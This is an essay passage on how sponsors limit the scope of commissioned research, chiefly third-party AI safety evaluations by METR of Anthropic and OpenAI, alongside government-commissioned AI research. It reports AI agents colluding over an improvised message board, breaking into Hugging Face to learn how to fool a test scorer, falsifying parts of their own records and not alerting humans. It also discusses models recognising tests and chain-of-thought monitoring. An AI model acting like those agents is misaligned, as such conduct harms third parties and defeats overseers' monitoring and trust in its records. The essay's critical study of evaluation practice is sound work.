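The most useful part of a disclosure is a statement of what readers cannot conclude. Most people who read a list of excluded topics won't work out how each one affects the answer, but the researcher can do it for them. ORCAA could have written, "We do not know whether these assessments are fair to disabled candidates," directly beneath its main finding. Where possible, the researcher should also show how much the answer would change if the assumption were false, so that readers can compare the two numbers.

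Finally, the statement should explain what the sponsor could remove from the report, whether it removed anything, and whether the researcher thinks this affected the conclusions. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a report mentions no problem because the researcher found none or because the sponsor removed the finding. The researcher can usually describe the kind of material removed without revealing it. METR, for example, published a statement of its terms with OpenAI.

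A weak statement for the incinerator report might appear on page 40 and read:

> This study compares the two sites under the client's terms of reference. Estimates assume normal operation and maintenance. The study does not cover wider questions of waste policy.

Every sentence is true, and a councillor who found the page would probably not be alarmed by any of them. An adequate version, assuming that the contract permits it, would stand in the summary directly under the ranking of the sites:

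> The city told me not to ask whether it needs an incinerator or whether anyone will maintain the filters. Officials said the council had already settled the first question, but gave no reason for excluding the second. The city would not show me the maintenance records for its existing plant. I recommend the riverside only if the city builds an incinerator and maintains its filters every year. The yearly chance of a dangerous release is about 0.1% with maintenance and 20% without it. If the city neglects the filters for even one year in the next thirty, the expected damage at the riverside exceeds the $10 million it would save by building there, and the railway yard is the better site. This report does not show that either site is safe or that the city needs an incinerator. The city saw a draft and could ask me to correct errors. It could also remove contractors' confidential prices, and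 it removed one table of them, which did not affect my ranking.

The engineer worked out the figure of one year in thirty from numbers she already had, without the city's records. With 29 years of maintenance and one of neglect, the yearly chances of a release add up to 29 × 0.1% + 20% = 22.9%. A release at the riverside would do $50 million of damage, so the expected damage is about $11.5 million. But the council needs the records to judge whether the city is likely to go thirty years without a lapse. An adequate statement lets councillors demand them before they vote. If officials still refuse, the councillors at least know that they are choosing a site without the evidence that matters most, but the statement can't supply that evidence.

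## What have AI companies excluded from the safety assessments they invited?

The engineer could tell the council what she had not examined only because her contract allowed it. Third-party evaluators of AI systems need the same permission from the companies they assess. METR has described its terms with Anthropic and OpenAI in enough detail to show what each company excluded. Anthropic wrote its own arguments about risk and invited METR to test them. OpenAI let investigators from METR and another research group use its records to answer an agreed list of questions.

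### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. By sabotage it meant actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' wishes, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting the data used to train its successors, and gave reasons for thinking each unlikely. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

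Anthropic chose sabotage as the subject of its report, which did not cover other dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's "risk report" could mistake METR's agreement about sabotage for a judgement that the models were safe.

METR saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers to METR's questions. METR thought the redactions were reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text.

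METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One concerned the model's **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which monitors can search for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such things down, it may learn to leave them out without behaving any better, and the monitors will then find nothing. Anthropic first answered that such pressure in training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

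The episode shows that a reviewer's questions can improve a company's argument, and that a company can give a wrong assurance, probably without meaning to, so an outsider needs some way of checking. METR planned to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. It found no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and the answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training from one model to the next, and it could not publish the answers. It acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's claims on trust, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

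*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* largely agrees with METR's review and the internal review, but does not endorse every concern they raised.

METR had larger reservations about the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make good behaviour in those tests less informative. METR also doubted Anthropic's evidence about the limits of what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up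 had pressured them to change their minds.

METR was harsher about a separate Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had again used a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the counting of one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests pointed the same way and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic could truthfully announce that METR agreed with its conclusion without revealing that METR thought its evidence was inadequate.

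Anthropic revised these last two reports in response to METR's criticism, so METR published two versions of each review. METR recommends reading the earlier one, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is a good practice, because someone who read only the later version would not know how much correction the first submission had needed. Between the two versions of the Opus 4.6 review, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

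Anthropic's control over publication was more troubling. It could check the first review for confidential information but made no changes. For the Opus 4.6 review, it could also veto publication. It did not use the veto, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR wants companies in future reviews to be able to redact text but not block publication. Even an unused veto may make a reviewer more cautious. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This limited the damage a veto could do, because readers could have asked what had happened to the review.

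Reviews of this kind are better at finding weak arguments than missing topics, because the company decides which dangers to discuss and the reviewer works through the company's reasons. METR can point out that 16 employees are too few, but it has less opportunity to investigate a danger that Anthropic never raised. METR distinguishes such a review from a full assessment, in which outsiders build their own case about the risk.

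### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether they could use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a command line. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many found they could leave messages for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software.

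*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and joined the investigation under contract to METR.

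On 29 July the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or meant to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
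7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The first six resembled questions in METR's proposal for investigating such incidents, published a day earlier.

The agreement excluded everything else, including three topics in METR's proposal: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The investigators also could not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

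OpenAI also set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software system that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The transcripts supported the reason for the end date, but the terms did not let the investigators check the reason for the start date. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI had told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July, but neither activity was in scope.

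METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators accepted and used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. They could request data and question OpenAI's researchers, but couldn't search its systems themselves. They also couldn't use the internal research prototype behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had shut this model down and that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators therefore couldn't run the most obvious experiment, giving the same model a solvable task to see whether it still cheated.

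OpenAI could redact any non-public information in the report, with one exception that the investigators secured at the start: they could outline the scope and terms of the investigation. On the first page, they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted". The redactions they note include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

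This is a strong scope statement by the standards of the last section, because it comes early, names the exclusions and explains the sponsor's powers. Its main weakness is that it gives OpenAI's reasons for the dates but none for ruling out the other topics.

### How the evidence grew

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. They eventually spent six days there over three visits.

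| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% of activity on the message board |

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was. They sent OpenAI a list of records that would help, but offered to go ahead without them as long as the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying a complete set would take much longer to assemble.

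On the second visit, the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to whoever wrote them and succeeded with only three. They reported this limitation in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to see a far larger set.

They tested the new set with a random sample of 100 messages and matched 99 to an agent whose transcript they had, though in six of these cases they couldn't find the step where the agent wrote the message. If the set had included the agents behind only 95% of messages, the chance of matching at least 99 would have been less than 4%. The check relied on AI agents to do the matching, but it is much better evidence that nothing important was missing than OpenAI's word.

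The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. If they had stopped after the second, they could have published an honest report that left out one of their most important results.

OpenAI at first accepted a report with a disclosed gap. It changed its mind after a draft stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI invited them back to address this limitation, which is how they obtained the data. A scope statement can therefore influence the sponsor as well as the readers, if the sponsor sees it in time to supply what is missing.

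### What the narrow inquiry revealed

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many reports had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its answers. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

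The agents also cooperated more than the investigators' readers expected. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked their own chances of passing to run experiments whose results would help the rest. When the attack began, 533 agents were established on the board, and more than 90% of them joined in. Many acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents tried to.

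In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agent appeared to take one action while taking another. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsifications. The agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to deceive the scorer, with only rare and weak signs of wanting to deceive people. The finding still matters because anyone investigating a later incident would rely on transcripts as evidence of what the agent did.

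They also had reason for caution because AI agents had done most of the reading. The investigators delegated it because a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had already warned that AI agents were much less reliable than human experts and had much worse judgement. Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes and expected that others remained. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

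The answers to the seven questions are still much more useful than a press release. They include facts that embarrass OpenAI, and other researchers can use them to decide what to look for. If OpenAI had wanted only reassurance, it would have had little reason to let outsiders ask whether its agents had concealed their actions.

### What the exclusions hid

On the question OpenAI added, the test clearly did contribute. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended method. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget will look widely for a way to cheat, and the software in this test happened to lead agents towards the system where they found one another.

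This answer is useful, but the agreement let the investigators examine only one likely cause, the test, and ruled out the same question about training. If the test was mainly at fault, OpenAI can repair or retire it. But replacing ExploitGym will do little good if training taught the models to cheat together whenever a task is hard enough, because they could do the same in other work.

The investigators found signs that training deserved attention, but couldn't follow any of them up. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. Several said that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. At the investigators' request, OpenAI supplied a transcript from 26 June in which an agent found other agents with different tasks already using such a board.

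The effect resembles that of the tobacco industry's support for asbestos research, where a true finding about one cause drew attention away from another. But nothing in the record shows that OpenAI wanted to hide the role of training. It may have wanted to protect trade secrets, or to get quick answers to questions that outsiders could settle in a few days. Still, even with a careful account of ExploitGym's faults, nobody outside the company has been able to compare them with the faults of the training.

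Most of the other exclusions concerned OpenAI's own conduct, so the public has to rely on the company's account of it. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' report. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI admitted it did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It also admitted that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test and that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI said it had since strengthened its monitoring and isolated its models better. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents.

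OpenAI deserves credit for these admissions, which make it harder to claim that the company used the narrow scope to hide its failures. But its admission that the old safeguards failed is easier to believe than its promise that the new ones work. Readers have outside evidence about what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why they won't do it again, because Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was out of scope.

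### Writing with the next invitation in mind

In an unusual footnote to their report, the investigators explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried a report which punished OpenAI for its openness would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions about the questions in scope.

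They were concerned about other people's access as well as their own. If a harsh report on one incident means that no outsider sees the next five, a milder report may leave the public better informed overall. But every researcher who depends on a sponsor can make this argument about every report, because there is always a next invitation. The argument also favours the company whatever the evidence, since nobody has to make a report harsher to keep access.

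The investigators' defence is plausible but incomplete. They published findings that OpenAI must have disliked, and they distinguish their conclusions from tone and emphasis. OpenAI commented on the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the drafts, and the investigators made edits in response. But emphasis affects what readers conclude, as the headline finding of the HireVue audit did. A researcher can change the emphasis without changing any substantive claim, for example by moving an alarming result from the first page to the fortieth.

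The footnote deserves praise for its candour, since most researchers in this position would say nothing, but it is vague. Readers learn that something influenced the text but not which sentences or how, so they can't correct for it. The investigators could have given an example or two. They could also have asked someone with no stake in future access to compare the drafts from before and after OpenAI's comments and publish a short statement on whether the changes had softened the report. They would probably have needed OpenAI's consent for this, because of its redaction right.

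### Were they right to accept?

Critics of the investigation objected that three people and six days were not enough for an incident of this size, and that the scope left out events as serious as those it covered, including the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to the investigators' lack of access to the main model and to the use of a model from the incident to analyse it. They argued that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation while keeping the power to redact the report and decide which investigators to invite back. Most of this criticism was aimed at OpenAI, and some of the same people praised the investigators' work. But one critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI would not show them how the agents' coordination began.

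Other readers replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data was inadequate, and that the investigators' report was much better than the company's account alone. The investigators added that they had never claimed to explain the root causes, which were out of scope.

The critics are right about the scope, but that doesn't mean the investigators should have refused. Suppose the limited report is worth 2 to the public, a full investigation 6, and OpenAI's account alone 0. If refusing would have led to either a full investigation or no outside report, it was the better choice only if a full investigation had more than a one-in-three chance. The chance was probably lower, because OpenAI was still in the middle of its own inquiry and chose not to open these topics even to people it trusted. Another evaluator might also have accepted the terms, and a less careful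 one might not have discovered how incomplete the transcripts were.

The value of 2 depends on the terms. If OpenAI had forbidden the investigators to describe the scope, readers could easily have taken the report as a general clearance, and it might have done more harm than good. The main justifications for the decision to accept the commission are that the investigators secured the right to state the limits before they started, and that their findings could count against the sponsor, unlike Project Camelot's. They could have bargained harder over training, perhaps by agreeing to OpenAI's seventh question only if it also covered other causes. It isn't clear whether they tried.

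Accepting was therefore reasonable for this one incident. Wijk and colleagues go further and call the exercise "an excellent precedent". That is true of the raw transcripts, the repeated visits and the published terms. But another company could cite the same precedent to justify choosing the dates, excluding its safeguards from the assessment and keeping a right to redact, and it might not invite researchers back if the first data proved insufficient.

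### Was "independent" the right word?

The word "independent" in the investigators' title is accurate in some respects. They took no fee, did their own analysis and reached their own conclusions. They also asked for records that would let them check whether OpenAI's selection was complete.

In METR's investigation, OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to every question, supplied all the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the text. OpenAI will also decide whether METR sees the next incident, and the investigators acknowledge that thinking about future access affected how they wrote. Michael Wagner used the phrase "independence by permission" for the academics who studied the 2020 election with Meta, and it applies equally well to METR's investigators.

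Unlike auditors, the investigators had no right to demand the records they needed. This weakens the answer a defender might give, that even auditors call themselves independent and that nobody who needs a company's records could meet a stricter standard. In some ways the investigators' work was closer to the agreed-upon procedures that accountants carry out, except that the investigators also drew conclusions.

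The choice of word matters because it is repeated more widely than the terms are. Forlini's article used "independent firms" in its headline and reported that OpenAI had restricted the dates, but it did not mention the seven questions or the ban on assessing safeguards. METR calls its reviews of Anthropic's reports "external", which means that the reviewers come from outside but does not imply that they controlled the inquiry. "External investigation on terms agreed with OpenAI" would have been a more accurate title for the Hugging Face report.

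## What have governments excluded from the AI research they commission?

Governments can set the scope of research because they pay for it or create the bodies that do it, whereas OpenAI could choose the dates METR studied because it held the records. Governments usually set the scope in one of three documents. A mandate is the law, resolution or ministerial instruction that gives a body its standing task. Terms of reference set the questions for a single inquiry, as they did for the British review of student finance. A research agreement is a contract between a public laboratory and outside partners. In the United States this is often a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory may share its staff and equipment with a partner but may not pay it, so the partner accepts the government's scope without payment.

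Governments have good reasons to limit research. One department may leave a question out because another is already studying it, though this division of work only helps if the other research is actually being done. Ministers may also keep a decision for themselves because voters can remove them but can't remove scientists. Weber's defence of conditional advice supports ministers in this as long as they are choosing an aim and not assuming a fact.

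### The 2020 dietary guidelines

Every five years the US Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services publish dietary guidelines, which influence school meals and other food programmes. A committee of outside scientists reviews the evidence first. Earlier committees had largely chosen their own questions, but for the 2020 edition the departments wrote the questions in 2018, before appointing any members, and invited public comment on them.

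In August 2019 the Washington Post reported that the list left out the effects of red and processed meat, ultra-processed foods and salt, and the environmental effects of what Americans eat. Critics suspected that the departments were protecting the food industry. The Department of Agriculture was open to that suspicion because it also promotes the sale of American farm products, including beef.

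The departments replied that settling the questions first helped them recruit members with the right expertise. They had chosen topics that mattered to public health and federal programmes, fell within the purpose of the guidelines, and didn't duplicate other federal guidance. They also said the committee would consider meat as part of people's overall diets.

This reply is better for some topics than for others. Salt was covered elsewhere, because the National Academies, which advise the government on science, were already revising the recommended intake of sodium. The departments were partly right about meat, because the committee's 2020 report linked diets high in red and processed meat to worse health. But a study of whole diets can't easily show how much of the harm comes from the meat itself. Ultra-processed foods weren't reviewed until the next committee, which reported in December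 2024 and found only limited evidence. The guidelines still leave out the environment, which the heads of both departments refused to include in 2015, against the advice of that year's committee.

The departments could have kept control of the guidelines without excluding anything. In December 2020 they rejected the committee's advice to lower the limits on added sugar and on alcohol for men. Anyone could compare the committee's report with the final guidelines and see what the departments had turned down. A government that rules out a question prevents this comparison because it leaves the public no evidence to see.

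### The American research agreement

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, set up a consortium in 2023 to develop ways of measuring AI systems. More than 280 organisations joined. In March 2025 the magazine WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from members, and it asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". According to WIRED, NIST had also dropped language that encouraged research on discrimination by AI models based on race, gender, age or wealth.

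Removing a term from a list of skills doesn't forbid anyone from studying the subject, and a member could still test for discrimination at its own expense. But the removal may work as an unwritten exclusion of the kind Galtung saw in Project Camelot, because a member that read the new agreement might well have kept a fairness project to itself.

The wording followed an executive order of January 2025, in which President Trump called for AI systems free of ideological bias. He had some electoral backing for this. In their 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, which they said imposed "radical left-wing ideas" (The National, 2026). Voters had therefore heard about the general direction, though not about the terms of a research agreement. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's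 directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, which his order defined to include diversity, equity and inclusion (Michigan Public, 2025). An elected government may decide what it wants to buy, but when it also tells researchers which kinds of bias count, it decides a premise of their research for them. For example, a study of whether a chatbot sounds left-wing won't show whether a model gives older job applicants lower scores.

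In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and refocused the group on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. It cited a 2020 law, the January 2025 order and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to MeriTalk, NIST had also removed "safety" about a year earlier from the name of the federal body that evaluates the most advanced models, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

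Some of the old safety work survived. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security, and another will help assess the risks and impacts of AI. A third group has "Bias Effects" in its title, but the problems NIST lists for it are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, not discrimination. That group will work with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. NIST doesn't say in its announcement that any other agency will take over the work on fairness.

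By October 2026, NIST had replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in most of the list of expertise it wants. The list covers governance, security vulnerabilities and explainability, but not safety, fairness or responsibility.

The public can read this list and the descriptions of the groups, but NIST offers the template of the agreement only to qualifying applicants and the complete list of activities only to members. Journalists revealed the 2025 changes, and the researcher who criticised them to WIRED did so anonymously. Existing members didn't have to reapply in 2026, but to stay in the consortium they had to sign an amendment to the old terms.

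The amendment also limits what members may say. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives them one approved paragraph about the consortium and says "any further public statements should not be made". Members may share NIST's own announcements, but should send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The rule may be innocent, since NIST was answering a question about LinkedIn branding and doesn't want companies to advertise their membership as an endorsement. Taken literally, though, it would also stop a scientist from publishing a list of what the consortium excludes. A member who wants to write a scope statement should ask NIST for permission before signing.

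### The British institute's change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

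Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also wanted the institute to consider risks from the models themselves, so its work would still include some dangers that have no human culprit. He promised to put the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, so any member could read it and challenge him.

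Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias and free speech elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on tools to counter bias and discrimination, and a programme on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that people adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither description mentions free speech. On bias, the programmes can't fully replace the institute, which can test some models before companies release them. Other researchers can test a released model for discrimination, but by then employers may already be using it.

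Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, agreed and said it had focused on security from the start. But the government launched the institute in November 2023 with a promise to explore all the risks of advanced AI, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of it. Either ministers had narrowed that promise or the institute had never acted on all of it. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the loss of attention to bias.

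In practice the limit seems to be more a matter of priority than a ban. In December 2025 researchers at the institute published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's political opinions, a subject close to the ones Kyle had set aside. Kyle left the department in September 2025, and a year later the institute still had its new name, the AI Security Institute.

### The UN panel and military AI

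In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and publishes an annual assessment of AI's opportunities and risks. In the founding resolution, governments limited the panel's work to the "non-military domain" before the panel had any members.

The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July 2026. The report quotes the restriction and states that it therefore doesn't address military uses of AI or lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution is also public. But the disclosure comes on page 45, just before the references, and the executive summary doesn't mention it. The panel also doesn't give the General Assembly's reason for the restriction.

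The most likely reason is that states already discuss these weapons elsewhere. Diplomats in Geneva have been debating autonomous weapons for years under a treaty on conventional weapons, and some governments hold separate summits on military AI. But these are meetings of states, many of which want to keep such weapons, so they don't replace the work of 40 scientists who serve in a personal capacity.

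The limit also separates subjects that belong together scientifically. The panel may ask whether AI helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, but it places chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military outside its mandate. The same model could give a terrorist and a military the same help, so readers learn about the danger from only some of its possible users.

The panel has considerable freedom within its mandate. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it can issue briefs on topics it chooses, its members must disclose their interests, and the UN can't review or approve its findings. That last protection is much stronger than METR's terms with OpenAI, which gave the company a right to redact. But governments chose the members. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, taking account of nominations from states, and the General Assembly appointed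 them.

The members accepted the exclusion of military AI. In their report, they plan further briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and space, but none on military AI, which would need a new decision by the General Assembly.

### Reports that make no recommendations

The panel also makes no policy recommendations. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, a journalist asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, answered that recommending policies was not the panel's role. He said that doing so would politicise its work, which would "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. The UN had created a separate forum for governments to discuss what to do. Ressa thought that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington,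 Beijing and Manila.

Another journalist replied that the UN's climate panel had spent decades describing the science without getting governments to act. Bengio said that scientists could still argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. This answers the objection about as well as anyone could, because the limit applies only to what the members write together. Likewise, an engineer whose contract barred her from recommending a site could still tell the newspapers what she thought, unless the contract also had a confidentiality clause.

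Evidence is hard to separate from advice. The panel's report calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option", and at the briefing Ressa said governments most urgently needed to shift from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems behind it. Both statements sound like recommendations. A ban on recommendations does little harm as long as researchers may still study what each policy would achieve. The panel looked at this and found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, but little evidence of how well they work.

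Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an older project with similar limits. The British government commissioned it after hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise the writers. Its full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026, cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and make no policy recommendations. The writers state both limits openly. They chose general-purpose AI because it was advancing fastest, and left policy to governments because they wanted to provide a shared account of the evidence.

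The focus on general-purpose AI leaves out software built for one purpose, such as many systems that recognise faces or score job applicants. National regulators deal with some of these, and academics have studied them for years. The UN panel does discuss narrower systems in fields such as medicine, but it too says its main topic is general-purpose AI.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report is also narrower than the 2025 edition. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and no longer has separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The British institute, which ministers had told not to focus on bias, provides the report's secretariat, but the experts who write the report control its contents. The shorter list allowed them to treat each risk in more depth. The UN panel has since taken up human rights and the environment,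 but readers need to know to look for those subjects in a second report.

### How governments differ from companies

Governments were more open than companies in most of these cases. Americans could comment on the dietary questions before the committee met, a British minister explained himself to Parliament, and the UN set its limit in a public resolution. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions in private, and the public learned of them only after the investigation. People can also vote against a government whose priorities they dislike. But research priorities may then change with each election, which makes it harder to study harms that take ten years to appear.

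A government's exclusion can also affect more researchers at once. When OpenAI kept METR from studying how it had trained its agents, the limit covered one incident at one company. NIST sent its new terms to a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations. If a government is a subject's main funder, few others may be able to replace it. Bengio pointed out at the UN briefing that most of the money in AI is private, and that society may need different information from what companies want. A company is unlikely to pay for research that shows its model to be unfair, so if a government stops funding it, only a few universities and charities may be left to study the question.

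Governments can also have a stake in what the research finds. American intelligence agencies want to use the language models that NIST's consortium is studying. The British government announced a new agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, in the same statement that removed bias from the institute's focus. Anthropic's chief executive said in the statement that he looked forward to exploring how its model Claude could improve public services. A government that plans to use a model to deal with benefit claimants has reasons not to find out that the model treats some of them unfairly. The conflict of interest is clearest at the UN, where the states that excluded military AI also command the armies that would use it.

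None of this proves that any of these governments wanted to hide something. But a researcher shouldn't trust a restriction just because it comes from an elected body. She can ask which other body is studying the excluded question, whether it has the money and access it needs, and when it will publish. Kyle could have named another body studying bias but, judging by his letter, not one studying free speech. The General Assembly could point to diplomatic talks, but not to a scientific panel.

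A researcher should also ask what she will be free to say. A government can require audits of AI companies by law, but nobody can easily force a government to let outsiders describe the terms of the research it commissions. METR secured the right to publish an outline of what OpenAI had excluded. Read literally, NIST's rules would require a consortium member to ask the agency before publishing a similar outline.

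## Who could set the questions instead of the company being assessed?

OpenAI let METR's investigators say what it had excluded from their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but they could ask only the questions OpenAI had agreed to. Outsiders could gain more control in several ways. A company can let evaluators work inside it and follow their own leads. Evaluators can publish the questions they think every investigation should answer. A legislature can make some questions compulsory, or a separate body can choose them, funded by money the company doesn't control. These arrangements differ in who chooses the questions, who pays, who controls access to the evidence and who can block publication. An evaluator can lose her independence through any one of these, even if she is free in the other three.

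### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to CNA, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with its lawyers and the architecture of its models. It fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share even the architecture when the stakes justify it.

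METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company may remove only information in narrow categories it defined in advance. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, if METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can describe the kind of material removed and publicly dispute the decision without revealing the text. METR had asked for terms like these after its review of the Opus 4.6 report.

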